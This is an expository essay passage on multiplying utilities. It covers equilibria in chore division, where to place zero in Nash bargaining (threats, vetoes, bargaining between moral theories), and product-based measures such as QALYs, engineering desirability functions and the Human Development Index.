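These small cases have one solution each, but the 2017 paper contains an example with four solutions. Ann and Ben share three chores, a, b and c, with disutilities of 1, 3 and 1 for Ann and 2, 1 and 1 for Ben. As Ann's workload grows, the efficient divisions give her chore a first, then c, then b. The product of disutilities starts at zero, goes up and down, and returns to zero when she does everything.

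| Ann does | Disutilities (Ann, Ben) | Product | Shape of the product along the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 2) | 2 | level spot on a rise |
| a and half of c | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | highest peak |
| a and c | (2, 1) | 2 | dip |
| a, c and a sixth of b | (2.5, 0.83) | 2.08 | lower peak |

All four are competitive equilibria in which nobody envies anybody. In each, nobody does any part of a chore that would be a smaller fraction of someone else's total burden. In the third row, for example, chore c is half of Ann's burden of 2 but would equal all of Ben's burden of 1, so Ann does it. In *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) prove this property for all divisions of bads.

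If c were worth 3 to each of them, the case would be positive, and the only solution would be for Ann to do a, Ben to do b, and the two to split c. If c were worth 2, the case would be null, and if it were worth 1 or less, the case would be negative.

In larger problems the number of solutions can grow exponentially with the number of people or chores, whichever is smaller. Bogomolnaia and colleagues propose choosing the solution with the highest product of disutilities, which is (1.5, 1.5) here. This almost always picks a single solution, but a tiny change in how much someone dislikes a chore can still produce a very different division. With three or more people, no rule that always picks a single efficient, envy-free division of bads can avoid such jumps. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also prove that a rule with a single answer can't guarantee both that nobody does worse than under an equal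 share of every chore and that nobody loses when a chore shrinks.

Dividing exemptions from chores, which are goods, does not reduce the problem to the usual division of goods. If three people have one chore to share, there are two units of exemption to hand out, since only one person's worth of work needs doing, but nobody can use more than one unit. Bogomolnaia and colleagues trace the differences between goods and bads to this limit, which the usual division of goods does not have.

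For bads alone, Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider a different rule more practical. It scales each person's disutilities so that doing all the chores would count as 1, then chooses the efficient division with equal scaled burdens. In the example, Ann does a and two thirds of c, which gives her a disutility of 5/3 and Ben 4/3, a third of each one's maximum. The rule gives one answer for each problem, doesn't depend on units, and varies continuously, but with three or more people, someone may envy another person's share. Two people never envy each other under this rule, because each does at most half of the total burden by their own measure, which leaves at least half for the other. In the example, each would find the other's share twice as heavy as their own.

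### When everyone must take one task

Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani (2024) study a more restricted problem in *Matching Markets with Chores*. There are as many tasks as people, and each person must take exactly one task's worth of work, which may combine parts of several tasks or be decided by lottery. No one pays or is paid.

Under this restriction, we can shift utilities upwards without harm for some purposes. If we add 100 to Ann's score for every task, her total rises by exactly 100 under every assignment, because her shares always add up to one. An assignment that was efficient or free of envy stays so, and the competitive equilibria stay the same, even when the shift turns chores into goods. Without the restriction, the same shift would change Ann's preferences, since she would gain by taking on more tasks.

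Adding a constant to every score does not preserve approximate fairness. This matters because an assignment that is exactly efficient and envy-free is computationally hard to find. With goods, maximising the product of utilities is a fast alternative, and it guarantees that nobody values another person's share at more than twice their own. But if all scores lie between 0 and 1 and we add 100 to each, every share is worth between 100 and 101. Nobody can then value another's share at more than 1.01 times their own, so every assignment meets the guarantee, and we can't use it to distinguish fair assignments from unfair ones. Shifting can also change which assignment has the highest product.

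Garg and colleagues therefore try the product of disutilities and find that neither minimising nor maximising it is fair. In their examples, two people face an easy task and a hard one. The easy task has a disutility of 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, and the hard one 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben. Both prefer the easy task, so every assignment is efficient.

| Ann's share of the hard task | Disutilities (Ann, Ben) | Product | Who envies whom |
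|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 1 | Ben envies Ann |
| half | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | nobody |
| all | (2, 0) | 0 | Ann envies Ben |

Minimising the product gives Ann the hard task, because Ben then has no burden. Raising her disutility for that task from 2 to 1,000 would not change the result. Maximising the product gives Ben the hard task, so he has a burden while, from his point of view, Ann has none. The only assignment without envy is the even split, which neither rule chooses.

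Garg and colleagues describe the minimising assignment as clearly efficient. It is efficient in this example, but larger groups need a tie-breaking rule, because once one person is at zero, every arrangement for the others, including wasteful ones, gives a product of zero.

Maximising the product over efficient outcomes works for ordinary chore division but fails here because of the one-task limit. Without that limit, Ben could do all of the easy task with no loss of utility, and the two of them would only have to share the hard one. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a fast method can find approximately fair and efficient assignments of chores.

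### Calculating a solution without running into zero

Even in ordinary chore division, an equilibrium is difficult to compute because the solutions are critical points of a function whose lowest values lie elsewhere. We could minimise the sum of the logarithms of the disutilities. This rules out a disutility of exactly zero, which has no logarithm, but the sum falls without bound as anyone's disutility approaches zero. In *Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*, Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2024) call the points where this happens "poles" and report that standard methods, which improve a solution step by step, head towards a pole from almost every starting point. In the example with three chores, such a method would move away from the peak at (1.5, 1.5) and might end with one person doing everything, although it would reach the dip at (2, 1) if it started close to it.

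Chaudhury and colleagues solve this by searching over wages instead of divisions of work. For given wages, each person has a best pay rate, the most money they can earn per unit of disutility. The researchers add up the logarithms of these rates and look for critical points of the sum. By itself this would create new poles, because all wages could fall towards zero together. They therefore require total wages to equal the total that people have to earn. Every equilibrium already meets this condition, so it excludes none of them, and they show that it adds no false ones. Since some wage now has to stay well above zero, everyone's best pay rate does too, and the logarithms can't diverge.

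The change also turns maximums into minimums. In equilibrium, each person's disutility equals the amount they must earn divided by their best pay rate. The equilibrium with the highest product of disutilities therefore has the lowest product of these pay rates, so a method that repeatedly lowers that product can reach it. The method may also stop at another equilibrium, since the problem still has many solutions. In numerical tests with up to several hundred people and 1,000 chores, one such method solved every instance tested, usually in 10 to 30 steps, while an earlier method failed on many of them.

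The 2024 programme covers linear disutilities, where each hour of a chore is as bad as the last. Tao and Zheng (2025), in *Fisher Meets Lindahl*, construct a programme without poles for a broader class of disutilities, in which spreading work over several chores can make it easier to bear. *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* (2026) extends the approach to labour markets with both goods and chores, but the resulting problem is still non-convex and generally hard to solve.

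These methods find an equilibrium but give no reason to prefer one over another. Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2025), in *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores*, give one for the equilibrium with the highest product of disutilities. They study a process in which wages rise for chores that too few people want to do and fall for chores that too many want, while total wages stay fixed. With linear disutilities, this process always returns to the highest-product equilibrium after a small enough disturbance. But they also construct markets in which several equilibria are stable in this way, so stability alone doesn't single out the one with the highest product.

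## Where should zero be placed, and who gains a veto from the choice?

Whether a score is negative depends on where we place zero on its scale. If we lower a sub-agent's zero far enough, all its scores become positive, and neither the veto nor the reversed rankings can occur. But moving a zero can change the winner even when no score is close to zero, because the product rule's ranking depends on the baselines of the utilities, though not on their units.

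We can see this by moving only the second sub-agent's zero in the earlier example, where option X has utilities (10, 2) and option Y has utilities (5, 5).

| Second sub-agent's zero | X | Y | Product of X | Product of Y | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lower | (10, 12) | (5, 15) | 120 | 75 | X |
| 1 lower | (10, 3) | (5, 6) | 30 | 30 | tie |
| unchanged | (10, 2) | (5, 5) | 20 | 25 | Y |
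| 2 higher | (10, 0) | (5, 3) | 0 | 15 | Y |

The second sub-agent prefers Y by 3 points in every row. With the lowest zero, choosing Y raises its score by only a quarter, which can't make up for halving the first sub-agent's score. With the highest zero, X gives it a score of zero, so it has a veto over X.

A sub-agent has more weight the closer its baseline is to its utility. If d is the baseline, the marginal weight of a sub-agent with utility u is 1/(u − d). At a utility of 5, the weight is 1/15 with a baseline of −10, 1/5 with a baseline of 0 and 1/2 with a baseline of 3.

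The effect is easy to measure when two people divide $100 and would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal. With equal weights, the first person's share is

50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

If your fallback is $20 and the other person has none, you therefore get $60. You gain 50 cents for each extra dollar in your own fallback and for each dollar you remove from the other person's.

### Six places to put zero

A small game from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows how much the placement of zero matters. The paper studies how agents with different values and no contact with each other might settle on a compromise. We can call the first player's actions "help" and "work alone". The second player can also do harm. Each pair gives the first player's utility and then the second's.

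| | Second helps | Second works alone | Second does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First helps | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| First works alone | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

The players can also agree on a lottery between these outcomes. If we apply the product rule and allow nobody to fall below the baseline, the choice of zero leads to these results:

| Baseline | Position of zero | Chosen outcome | Can an available option fall below zero? |
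|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, if it is (2, 5) | (2, 5) | (2, 5) | yes |
| No agreement, if both then work alone | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | yes |
| Guaranteed minimum | (−3, 3) | (2, 5) | yes |
| Random dictator | (3.5, 3.5) | (4, 4) | yes |
| Worst feasible outcome for each | (−4, 2) | (2, 5) | no |
| Origin at (−10, −10) | (−10, −10) | (4, 4) | no |
| Origin at (−20, 0) | (−20, 0) | (2, 5) | no |

With the *status quo* as zero, people can veto any change that leaves them no better off than today. If the first player currently helps and the second works alone, the second already has the best outcome available, so it can veto every change. This baseline suits a voluntary contract, where nobody should lose what they already have, but it is harder to defend if the present arrangement is unfair.

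*No agreement* is the same as the status quo only if failed talks leave everything as it was. In a pay dispute, the status quo is the current wage, but failed talks may lead to a strike. In the game, if the players can't agree, each does best by working alone, whatever the other does. The first player can then veto (2, 5) and the second can veto (5, 2). In general, the no-agreement baseline gives the strongest position to whoever would suffer least from a breakdown.

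A player's *guaranteed minimum* is the most the player can secure whatever the others do. By working alone, the first player can secure −3 and the second 3. If zero is placed at these minimums, each player can veto any outcome that does not improve on their own. This baseline assumes that everyone else does their worst, so people who depend on others for survival have a very low guaranteed minimum and therefore little weight.

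A *random dictator* lottery picks one player, who then chooses the outcome. Each player here has an even chance of getting their favourite, so zero lies halfway between (5, 2) and (2, 5). Players can veto any option that is no better for them than the lottery. Because the lottery is itself an option, at least one option always leaves nobody below zero. But if no option is better than the lottery for everyone, the players gain nothing by bargaining.

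Zero can be placed at each player's *worst feasible outcome*, the lowest utility that player could get from any available option. Nobody can then fall below zero, and players can veto only the options that are worst for them. The drawback is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. If we remove the harmful action from the game, the worst utilities become (2, 2), and the rule chooses (4, 4) instead of (2, 5). The second player therefore gains from having the harmful action available.

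The last candidate is the *origin* of Nakamura and Kaneko, a state that is terrible for everyone. If this state is strictly worse for everyone than any available option, all scores are positive and nobody has a veto. Nakamura and Kaneko prove that with this baseline, the product is the only social welfare function that meets their criteria.

The result still depends on which terrible state we choose as the origin, as the last two rows of the table show. People's preferences between lotteries determine how far that state lies below the available options for each person. Suppose one policy gives two people gains of 3 and 8 over the present, and another gives them gains of 5 and 6. With the present as the origin, the second policy wins by 30 to 24. Now suppose the origin is a worldwide catastrophe, which is 1,000 points worse than today for the first person but only 2 points worse for the second,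 who cares little about distant strangers. The scores become (1,003, 10) and (1,005, 8), and the first policy wins by 10,030 to 8,040. The first person has lost almost all influence over the choice because they care more about the catastrophe, even though the choice has nothing to do with it.

### Bargaining between moral theories

Choosing a baseline is especially difficult when the sub-agents are moral theories. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider someone who has to act while finding several theories partly convincing. They treat the theories as bargainers and use the weighted product, weighting each theory by the person's *credence* in it (how probable the person thinks it is that the theory is correct). When people bargain and fail to agree, there is a definite outcome. Theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is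 no such outcome, and we have to look for a baseline that leads to sensible recommendations.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three kinds of zero point. The first is the "anti-utopia point", which gives every theory its worst utility among either all available options or only the efficient ones. The second is the random dictator, where each theory's chance of being picked equals its credence. The third comes from outside the set of utilities, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

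In the simplest case, two theories disagree about two acts. With zero at the anti-utopia point, the recommendation is a lottery that selects each theory's preferred act with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. For example, someone with 99% credence in one theory should follow it with 99% probability.

Other baselines can change this completely. We can scale each theory so that its worse act has a utility of 0 and its better act a utility of 1. Let s and t be the distances of the two baselines below 0. At the highest product, the gains over the baselines are in proportion to the credences, so the 99% theory's preferred act gets a probability of

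0.99 × (1 + s + t) − s,

or the nearest value between 0 and 1.

| Baseline of the 99% theory | Baseline of the 1% theory | Probability of the 99% theory's preferred act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 0 | −0.02 | 100% |
| −50 | 0 | 49% |
| −99 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 49.5% |

In the fourth row, the 1% theory determines the act. The baseline is a disaster according to the 99% theory, so the difference between the two acts is small by comparison on that theory's scale. If the baseline is doing nothing, for example, a theory on which inaction is terrible has little influence over what to do instead. In the last row, the baseline is halfway up the 1% theory's scale, so the rule against falling below it guarantees at least an even chance of the act that theory favours.

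Greaves and Cotton-Barratt connect this with *fanaticism*, in which theories with tiny credence determine decisions. In their example, a woman is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to them, because there are so many insects. Maximising expected value across theories can lead to this choice. The product rule is somewhat less prone to fanaticism, but the table shows that this depends on the baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether the conditions for fanaticism hold in real cases, and whether fanaticism is always a mistake.

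The random dictator behaves differently because credence counts twice, as a weight and as part of the baseline. Take three acts with utilities (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). With zero at the anti-utopia point, the rule picks the compromise, (0.7, 0.7), for any credence in the first theory from 0.3 to 0.7. But at a credence of 0.7, a random dictator already gives the first theory an expected utility of 0.7, so the compromise gives it no gain over the baseline. The rule then recommends a lottery with a 40% chance of the first act and a 60% chance of the compromise.

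In another of their examples, a grant-maker weighs four applications under two moral theories, one that counts the welfare of all species and one that counts only human welfare. The utilities come from the example, and the products below assume equal credence in the two theories.

| Application | All species | Humans only | Product, zero at the worst efficient options (10, 0) | Product, zero at the worst of all options (−50, 0) |
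|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 | excluded | 0 |

Cash transfers are better than the rat experiments according to both theories, so nobody would fund the experiments. Yet if the experiments count towards the baseline, they lower the zero of the all-species theory by 60 points, and cash transfers overtake disease eradication. Merely proposing the experiments therefore reduces the influence of the theory that rates them worst. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to set zero using only the efficient options.

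That repair also lets inefficient options fall below zero, so an option that is terrible according to both theories would get a high positive product. The grant-maker must exclude such options before multiplying.

The worst outcome also depends on how many decisions we consider together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters much more. If she considers the decisions separately, with zero at the worst available outcome each time, she should flip a coin for each. If she considers them together, she should let two die and donate to preventing extinction. With the numbers in the example, this has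 a utility of 9 on both theories, while the coin flips have an expected utility of 0 on both.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a defect, because nobody can consider all decisions at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. They tentatively conclude that the product is worse than at least one version of maximising expected value. That version bases its common unit on the spread of each theory's utilities across the options, so the rat experiments can affect it too, unless the spread is measured only among efficient options.

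### Is a zero easier to justify than a unit?

Every rule considered so far needs something that preferences alone don't provide. Adding utilities requires weights and units, maximising the minimum requires zeros and units, and multiplying utilities requires weights and zeros. Some defenders of the product argue that its requirements are the best of the three, because we have more grounds for choosing a zero than for choosing a unit.

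We can set everyone's zero at the same outcome, such as a default world in which people leave each other alone, without claiming that it is equally good for all of them. But to set a unit, we have to say that some improvement for one person matters exactly as much as some improvement for another, and their separate choices can't show that.

Once we have weights and zeros, and some available option gives everyone a positive utility, we can choose units in which the product's choice also maximizes both the sum and the minimum. For example, if we allow lotteries between X and Y, the product is highest for a one-third chance of X and a two-thirds chance of Y, which gives (6⅔, 4). As in the proof of Nash's theorem, we then choose units in which both utilities equal 1. X becomes (1.5, 0.5) and Y becomes (0.75, 1.25). Every lottery between them now has a sum of 2, and none gives both sub-agents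 more than 1. So someone who wants to maximize the sum and someone who wants to help the worst-off could both accept the product's choice.

But the same construction works for any zero. If we lower the second sub-agent's zero by 10, the product selects X, and we can find units in which X has both the highest sum and the highest minimum. So the agreement between the rules doesn't support one zero over another. The construction also works only when some option lifts everyone above zero, and in the problem cases no option does.

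Finding a unit is also less hopeless than the argument implies. If acting on a preference requires a sacrifice, the size of the sacrifice someone will make might supply a unit. Setting zero at the default world is open to dispute, because people who do well in that world have a strong reason to defend it as the natural place for zero.

It isn't obvious that we should measure from a bad outcome. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, points out that Nash's axioms give different results depending on whether we describe a negotiation as gains over no agreement or as sacrifices from an ideal. He gets solutions that are the same under both descriptions by limiting the independence axiom to sets of options where nobody does worse than without a deal and nobody exceeds their ideal. On a scale where no agreement is 0 and each party's largest possible gain is 1,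 any such solution lies between the outcome with the highest sum and the best outcome with equal gains.

### Parties that like the default

A party that is content with the default has the strongest bargaining position, because it needs nothing from the others. Suppose several groups with different values are bargaining over the long-term future, and zero is set at "no future at all". *Anti-natalists*, who think it wrong to bring new people into existence, may regard this as the best outcome. They would then score every future with people in it below zero, and could veto all such futures however little weight the anti-natalists were given.

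Moving the default to "more of the same" also gives a veto to anyone who is happy with the way things are going. An origin in Nakamura and Kaneko's sense has to be terrible for everyone, so extinction can't serve as one here, though a future full of suffering might.

Defaults that sound fair can cause the same difficulty. Suppose two groups share a charity budget of $100, and the default lets each spend $50 as it likes. Each values a dollar for its favourite charity at 1 and a dollar for the other group's favourite at 0. A third charity is worth 0.4 per dollar to both. Spending everything on it gives (40, 40), which is worse for both than the default of (50, 50), so they have no bargain to make. If it were worth 0.7 per dollar, both would gain by switching to it. Such compromises are rare when each group has a charity that suits it very well. Measuring from an unspent budget would make more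 options count as gains, but groups that could do better with their own $50 would have reason to object.

One remedy is to bargain over many issues at once, as in Jenny's case, so that a group can concede one issue and gain on another it cares about more. This doesn't help when a group cares about only one issue.

We could also allow outcomes that leave some parties below the default. In a negotiation between people, those who expect to lose may then refuse to take part. This objection is weaker when one person is weighing several moral theories, since a theory can't refuse to take part. But without the restriction, we need another way to prevent two negative scores from multiplying into an apparent gain.

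### Threats

Some parties can make the default worse for others. If two people divide $100 and one of them can commit to an act that would cost her $10 and the other person $20, the fallbacks become (−10, −20), and her share rises from $50 to $55 without her having to carry out the threat. Such a threat raises her share whenever it would hurt the other person more than it would hurt her.

Nash analysed such threats in a later paper (1953). As Treutlein describes the model, each player first chooses what to do if talks fail, and the product rule then determines the agreement, using the resulting fallback as zero. In the game with the harmful action, the second player threatens harm and the first responds by working alone, which puts zero at (−3, 2). The agreement then gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, whereas each would get 4 without the threat. The first player would do better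 even with no deal if both worked alone, since each would then get 3.

Nash defended this baseline with further axioms, one of which requires that removing some of a player's possible actions never makes that player better off. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor, rejects the corresponding axiom for a related solution in which the parties can also pay each other. Under that solution, someone who gains the ability to do something they are indifferent to, but that another person would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not doing it. People would therefore have a reason to invent ever worse ways of hurting each other.

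Diffractor's counterexample to the axiom is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, through no fault of your own, a sensible opponent will swerve. If you are given a steering wheel, you have one more option but are worse off, because your opponent can now insist that you swerve some of the time.

The post proposes a fallback that each party would want to carry out. It uses a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal, like a traffic light, recommends an action to each party. No party gains by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. Treutlein's game has only one such equilibrium, in which both players work alone. This places zero at (3, 3), and the product rule chooses (4, 4) whether or not the harmful action is available.

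Diffractor points out two problems with this. Many games have a range of correlated equilibria, so the parties may argue about which to use as the fallback. In Chicken, each driver would want the equilibrium in which the other swerves. With more than two parties, we also need to know what each group could achieve by itself, which depends on whether the outsiders cooperate, fight or form groups of their own.

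One commenter on the post argued that the fallback should be whatever happens when talks break down, since otherwise a party might do better by walking away. But nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that an agreement has prevented, so we could only estimate it from cases where bargaining fails. The same commenter noted that an equilibrium fallback gives parties a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, so that harmful acts become part of an equilibrium.

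Treutlein also has doubts about Nash's threats. They work only if a party can commit to an act it would rather not carry out, and people often can't. He thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse agreements based on coercion, and therefore not to count a threatened outcome as zero. But he adds that whether a proposal is extortion or a fair trade depends on what we take as the default. "Pay me or I will stop watering your plants" is a threat if the watering was already due, and an offer to continue a service if it wasn't. So ruling out threats isn't enough to determine the baseline.

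For further work, he points to Diffractor's later proposal, the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction). In its simplest case, Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob's three acts are worth (40, 0), (30, 30) and (39, −100) to Bob and Alice, in dollars. If threats set the baseline, Bob threatens the third act. The two then choose the second act, which has the highest total, and split the gain over that threat equally, leaving Bob with $99.50 and Alice with a loss of $39.50. Under the ROSE value they also choose the second act, but Alice pays Bob only the $10 he needs to do as well as under his favourite act. Bob gets $40 and Alice gets $20, whether or not the third act is available.

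This protection can go too far. Suppose Bob, a baker, has a loaf that is worth nothing to him and $5 to Alice. She can buy it for almost nothing, even if the ingredients cost him $1. If they agree on a price before he bakes, the price covers his costs, but Alice still gets nearly all the gain. When both people can act, the ROSE value averages over the order in which they take the initiative.

Using an equilibrium as zero also ignores what groups of players can do together. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get (5, 5, 15) in equilibrium, when each pursues their own goals. The first two can instead cooperate and get 8 each, which leaves the third with 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third 15, so if the third player insists on at least their equilibrium payoff, the first two do better by cooperating without them.

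Treutlein suggests setting each player's zero at what that player could get if the others formed whatever groups were worst for that player, without acting against their own group's interests. In this example, the third player's zero falls from 15 to 5, and the baseline becomes (5, 5, 5). He offers this as a way to reach stable agreements, but here the product rule chooses (7, 7, 11), which is not stable because the first two players can still get 8 each without the third.

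Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, set each person's zero at what that person would get alone, and use the threats of groups only to exclude outcomes. For example, suppose three people can share $120, nobody can get anything alone, and the first two can earn $90 together and divide it as they like. An equal split gives these two only $80, so they would leave. Among the splits that give them at least $90, the product of the three shares is highest at (45, 45, 30). If we instead set the pair's zeros at $45 each, the rule would also share the remaining $30 equally. The result would be (55, 55, 10), which gives the pair $20 more than they could get by leaving.

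## When is a veto at zero what one wants?

In some cases a zero ought to cancel everything else. Suppose a charity ships vaccine to a remote district. The number of people it protects is the number of doses, times the share that stay cold on the way, times the share of people for whom a good dose works. If the refrigeration fails completely, the charity protects nobody, however many doses it ships. Adding up scores for supply, refrigeration and effectiveness could still give the programme a respectable total, but multiplying the three quantities gives zero, which is correct.

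### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two things *substitutes* if one can take the place of the other, like two brands of rice, and *complements* if each is worth more when there is more of the other, like doses and refrigeration. An extra unit of x adds 1 to the sum x + y whatever y is, but it adds y to the product x × y, which is nothing if y is zero. Left and right shoes are stricter complements, because an extra left shoe is useless without a matching right one, so the number of pairs is the minimum of the two. Doses and refrigeration can partly replace each other, since doubling the doses makes up for halving the share that stays cold.

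A choice between two lotteries can show whether someone treats two things as complements. *The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) gives an example with health and length of life. The first lottery offers an even chance of 1 year in poor health or 25 years in excellent health. The second offers an even chance of 1 year in excellent health or 25 years in poor health. Both give the same chances of a long life and of good health, so anyone who adds separate scores for the two must be indifferent between the lotteries. Most of us would prefer the first, because good health is worth more if it lasts. If excellent health counts as 1 and poor health as 0.4, multiplying by the years gives the first lottery an average score of 12.7 and the second 5.5.

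This argument supports multiplying the ingredients of one good but not the welfare of separate people, because your health doesn't lose its value when a stranger falls ill. Giving each person a veto needs a different justification, such as a right to refuse.

### Zero years of life

Health economists compare treatments by *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. They multiply the years a patient lives by a score for the quality of her health, where 1 is perfect health, so ten years at 0.7 count as seven. To justify the multiplication, Miyamoto and colleagues start from the premise that if a patient has zero years to live, her state of health makes no difference. They call this the *zero-condition* and see no need to test it on patients, because "zero years in good health" and "zero years in pain" describe the same event.

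They then assume that, for any fixed state of health, people care only about the average length of life. A coin flip between 0 and 20 years is then as good as 10 years for certain. This makes the utility of T years in state Q a straight line,

V(Q) × T + A(Q),

where V(Q) is the slope and A(Q) the height at zero years. By the zero-condition, all the lines meet at T = 0, so A(Q) is the same number for every state of health. We can shift a utility scale freely, so we can set this number to zero, which leaves V(Q) × T.

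Real patients may prefer 10 certain years to the coin flip. A second theorem allows for this by replacing T with a curve W(T). Besides the zero-condition, it requires that a patient's choices between certain lifespans and gambles be the same in every state of health in which she cares how long she lives. Miyamoto and colleagues extend the result to any number of attributes. If all but one of them have a level at which nothing else matters, and those attributes meet the same condition on gambles, utility is a product.

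Meeting the zero-condition isn't enough to justify multiplying utilities. We also need evidence about how the factors combine above zero. Miyamoto and colleagues mention a patient whose health was almost intolerable but who wanted to live at least five more years, to see his son graduate from high school. Someone like him might want more years up to the graduation and none after it. If in better health he would always want more years, no product can represent his preferences, even though they meet the zero-condition. Other patients won't give up any time for better health when they have little time left, and a product can't represent their preferences either.

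Negative factors also cause no problems in the case of health. Some states of health are worse than death, and their quality number is negative. Ten years in such a state are worse than one, and multiplying by a negative number correctly gives the longer period the lower score. Time can't be negative, so two negatives never multiply to a positive. Because quality can be negative, zero isn't the lowest score. Immediate death scores 0, while a year at a quality of −0.5 scores −0.5.

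### Designs that fail one requirement

Engineers use the geometric mean to reject designs. In 1965 E. C. Harrington proposed rating each property of a design on a *desirability* scale from 0 to 1 and taking the geometric mean of the ratings. George Derringer and Ronald Suich simplified the scale in 1980. A property outside its tolerance scores 0, a property at its target scores 1, and the score rises between the two along a curve the engineer chooses.

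Derringer and Suich's example is a rubber compound for tyre treads, with requirements for abrasion resistance, stiffness, stretch and hardness. The abrasion index has to exceed 120, and its score reaches 1 at 170. Their best recipe had desirabilities of about 0.19, 1, 0.66 and 0.93, with a geometric mean of 0.58 and an ordinary average of 0.69. The ordinary average would rank this recipe below a compound that scores 0 for abrasion resistance and 1 for everything else, which averages 0.75. If a tread with an index below 120 wears out too fast to sell, the veto is correct, because the right hardness can't make up for that.

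A veto at zero gives all rejected designs the same score. A compound with an abrasion index of 119 and three perfect properties scores 0, and so does one that fails all four requirements badly. This doesn't matter to someone choosing among finished designs if at least one of them passes. But a computer search that starts among the rejected designs gets no direction for improvement, because small changes leave the score at zero. Such a start is likely when there are many requirements. If six independent properties each fall within tolerance in one design out of ten, only one design in a million scores above zero.

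Harrington's curves avoid the ties because they approach zero without reaching it. For a property with limits on both sides, his curve gives 0.37 at either limit. The curve's exponent sets how steeply it falls. With an exponent of 2, a property twice as far from the middle as the limit gets 0.018, and one three times as far gets 0.0001. A search can therefore rank failed designs by how close they are to passing. But a failed design can also score higher than an acceptable one. With four properties, a design with one property 1.5 times as far from the middle as its limit and the other three perfect scores 0.57, while a design exactly at all four limits scores 0.37.

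### The Human Development Index

The zeros are harder to defend in the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes to compare countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010 the HDI was the ordinary average of the three scores. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean, so that a high score in one dimension would no longer make up for a low one at a constant rate.

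Each score is a country's position between a minimum and a maximum, with income on a logarithmic scale. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the minimums at 20 years of life, 0 years of schooling and $100 of annual income per person. Benin, for example, scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.515. The ordinary average would be 0.525, so the choice of formula hardly matters when no score is close to zero.

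UNDP calls the minimums "natural zeros" and gives a reason for each. The minimum for life expectancy is 20 because no country in the 20th century had a lower one. The income minimum is low because the poorest economies produce a lot that official statistics miss. The schooling minimum is zero because societies can subsist without formal education. This suggests that life without schools can still go well in other respects, but a zero for education makes the whole HDI zero.

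Elsewhere, UNDP avoids this result. It takes the ordinary average of adults' past schooling and children's expected schooling, so a country where no adult went to school can still have a positive education score. When it measures inequality with a geometric mean across people, it first adds a year to everyone's schooling because the formula doesn't allow zeros.

Critics objected to the new formula within weeks. Aid Watch's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010) pointed out that in practice the score that pulls an index down is usually a very low income, which is most common in Africa. The biggest losers included Zimbabwe, Liberia and Burundi. These countries had decent life expectancy and schooling for their very low incomes, an achievement that earlier reports celebrated.

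The most detailed criticism came from Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's HDI constant if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount is $0.51 for Zimbabwe, $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise its HDI. The highest amount is over 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income is only 460 times the poorest's. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

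We can trace the 51 cents to the position of zero. In 2010 the income minimum was $163, which according to the UN notes for that year was the lowest income any country had ever recorded, in Zimbabwe in 2008. For an income of Y and a life expectancy of L, one more year of life raises the health score by a fraction 1/(L − 20) of itself, and one more dollar raises the income score by a fraction 1/(Y × log(Y/163)). The implied value of a year is the first fraction divided by the second:

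Y × log(Y/163) / (L − 20).

This value approaches zero as income falls towards $163. UNDP had lowered the minimum to $100 by 2011, as shown in a copy of that year's technical note from BYJU'S (2018), an education company. The next table applies both minimums to two countries, one roughly in Zimbabwe's position in the 2010 report and one roughly in Qatar's.

| Income minimum | Value of a year: income $176, life expectancy 47 | Value of a year: income $79,400, life expectancy 76 | Ratio |
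|---|---|---|---|
| $163 | $0.50 | $8,770 | about 17,500 |
| $100 | $3.69 | $9,470 | about 2,600 |

Lowering the minimum by $63 multiplies the poor country's figure by seven and raises the rich country's by 8 percent, though nothing about life in either country has changed. Ravallion found that the geometric mean, not the new bounds alone, had caused the drop in the value of longevity. But he added that other bounds would have made the values less sensitive to the new formula.

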